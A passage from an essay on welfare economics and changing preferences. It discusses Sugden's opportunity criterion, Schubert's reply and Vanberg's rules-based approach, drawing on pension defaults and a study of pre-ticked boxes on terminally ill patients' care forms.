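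This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the standard to settle every case. It doesn't show that people never have a stable preference that a nudge could serve, and Sugden agrees that Edna's case is unproblematic. His 2017 reply doesn't cite Elster, but it deals with a related subject. Elster asks how a person's wants came to change, while Sugden doubts that the person had a settled want before or after the change.

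### Valuing opportunity

Sugden proposes that economists stop trying to satisfy preferences and instead value people's opportunities to choose. He set out this "opportunity criterion" in 2004 and later extended it to people whose preferences are unstable. An employee might be offered two pension accounts that hold the same amount of money. She can withdraw from the first whenever she likes, but from the second only after she turns sixty. She can do anything with the first account that she can do with the second, by leaving the money alone until then. The first therefore gives her more opportunity, and we can tell this without knowing what she wants now or will want later.

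This avoids choosing between the earlier and the later self. Sugden imagines a person who identifies with her past, present and future actions. If she saves at thirty and empties the account at fifty to open a café, both decisions are hers, and neither self needs the other's approval.

The criterion also works for the fox. A fence takes away an opportunity whether or not he still wants grapes, so we can object to it without first deciding whether his indifference is autonomous. Sugden does connect opportunity with something like autonomy, writing that the more opportunities a person had when choosing a way of life, "the more that way of life is his". This is close to Elster's suggestion that we should be suspicious when people with few options are content. But Sugden values the options themselves, while Elster uses them as evidence about what people want.

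The criterion is less helpful when someone uses his opportunities badly. The exchanges of bread and wine that ruined Elster's lover of novelty were all opportunities he took. Opportunities at different ages can also conflict, since someone free to spend everything at thirty may have very few options at seventy.

The criterion also doesn't settle which default an employer should choose. If changing one's pension choice were free, both kinds of plan would give employees exactly the same opportunities. If it costs the equivalent of $250, saving is slightly harder under the traditional plan and not saving is slightly harder under automatic enrolment, so neither plan includes all the options available under the other.

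Schubert (2015), in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, replies to Sugden that people reasonably want to restrict some of their future choices. He cites, among other works, David Sally's "I, Too, Sail Past", an article about self-control and Odysseus, whose story Elster took as his model. An employee who knows that she empties her pension account every time she changes jobs might well prefer an account that stays locked until she is sixty, because for her the extra opportunity to withdraw is a nuisance.

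Choi and colleagues think that job changes are a key weakness in the American pension system, and that making old accounts harder to empty could greatly increase the effect of automatic enrolment. They cite a model in which bias towards the present both keeps people enrolled and makes them spend the money once they can get at it.

Sugden could allow for people like this employee by counting the locked account as one more opportunity, leaving her free to choose it or the open one. But if she locks her money away at thirty and badly wants it at fifty, she has fewer options at fifty than she would have had, and Sugden's criterion gives no reason to think that is good. Schubert's reply seems right about her. It doesn't justify locking everybody's account, though, because an employee who never asked for a lock is more like the rowers than like Ulysses, who asked to be tied up.

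### Rules that people would agree to

A pension system needs rules about locked accounts and about what happens to people who do nothing. Viktor Vanberg (2014), in *Evolving Preferences and Welfare Economics*, thinks economists should ask which rules people would agree to live under, not which ones best satisfy their preferences. This follows from his "choice individualism", which starts from what people actually choose. His approach comes from the economists F. A. Hayek and James Buchanan, and it addresses the same problem of changing preferences that Elster does. In *Two kinds of political economy*, Vanberg contrasts Buchanan's approach with welfare economics.

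If a farmer sells a horse and neither side has been forced or deceived, an economist's only evidence that both gained is that both agreed. Vanberg extends this reasoning to rules. Employees who know that their wishes about saving will change can still agree that employers should enrol everyone, that anyone may opt out, and that savings stay locked until sixty. They have to decide by their current preferences, because they have no others. Vanberg requires their choices to be voluntary and informed. An expert may tell them that most people later wish they had saved more, and help them form a more realistic idea of what they will want at seventy, but may not overrule them on the grounds of knowing more.

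Surveys are only limited evidence that people agree to nudges. Sunstein cites majorities in favour of nudges towards healthy living in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia. Sugden suspects that some of these people think nudges are good for others, and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback. If so, Seip's remark about binding others applies to them too. Even with majority support, someone who voted against locked accounts will have hers locked without her agreement.

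A more basic objection, made in 2023, is that circumstances shape people's preferences about rules just as they shape their other preferences, and that giving people information may not be enough to make their choices their own. Even views about who should be in charge can depend on who already is. Research has found that villagers change their views about the roles of men and women after having a woman as a local leader. Similarly, someone who has spent her working life under automatic enrolment may think it obviously fair, while her cousin in a country without it may think that nobody should touch a person's wages without asking, so each would vote for the rule she knows. The objection doesn't mention Elster, but it raises his question about wants that adjust to what is available.

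Part of the evidence for it comes from an experiment by Scott Halpern and colleagues with terminally ill patients, who had to choose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. The form had one box already ticked for some of them:

| Box already ticked | Patients choosing comfort |
|---|---|
| Comfort | 77% |
| Neither | 66% |
| Prolonging life | 43% |

The researchers then told the patients about the different forms and how they could have influenced the answers, and let them change their answers. Only two of 132 did. If the three groups were equally large, and the patients whose forms had no box ticked in advance show what the others would have chosen, the ticked boxes had changed about fifteen people's answers. So most of those fifteen apparently kept the answer the form had led them to give, even after learning of its influence.

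This is awkward for Vanberg, because these patients had the information and it made almost no difference. But their answers may still pass Colburn's test of covert influence, since nearly everyone kept the same choice after learning about the boxes. Perhaps they had found good reasons for it by then, or perhaps they were too tired or ill to reconsider. We can't tell which from the numbers.

Those who raise the 2023 objection want people to get better at examining their own preferences. An employer could teach new staff a simple investing rule, such as dividing their savings equally among the available funds, and let them decide rather than setting a default. Von Weizsäcker accepts that other people constantly influence what we want, but would still rely on the resulting preferences as long as no single influence has a monopoly.

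Vanberg's approach requires people to have heard enough about other arrangements to object to their own. Nobody has preferences that owe nothing to their surroundings, and neither proposal would produce them, but his approach doesn't depend on them. Before a vote on the pension rules, the employee and her cousin could spend an evening comparing payslips. If each still preferred the system she grew up with, Vanberg would let each country keep its own, without having to say which woman was better off.
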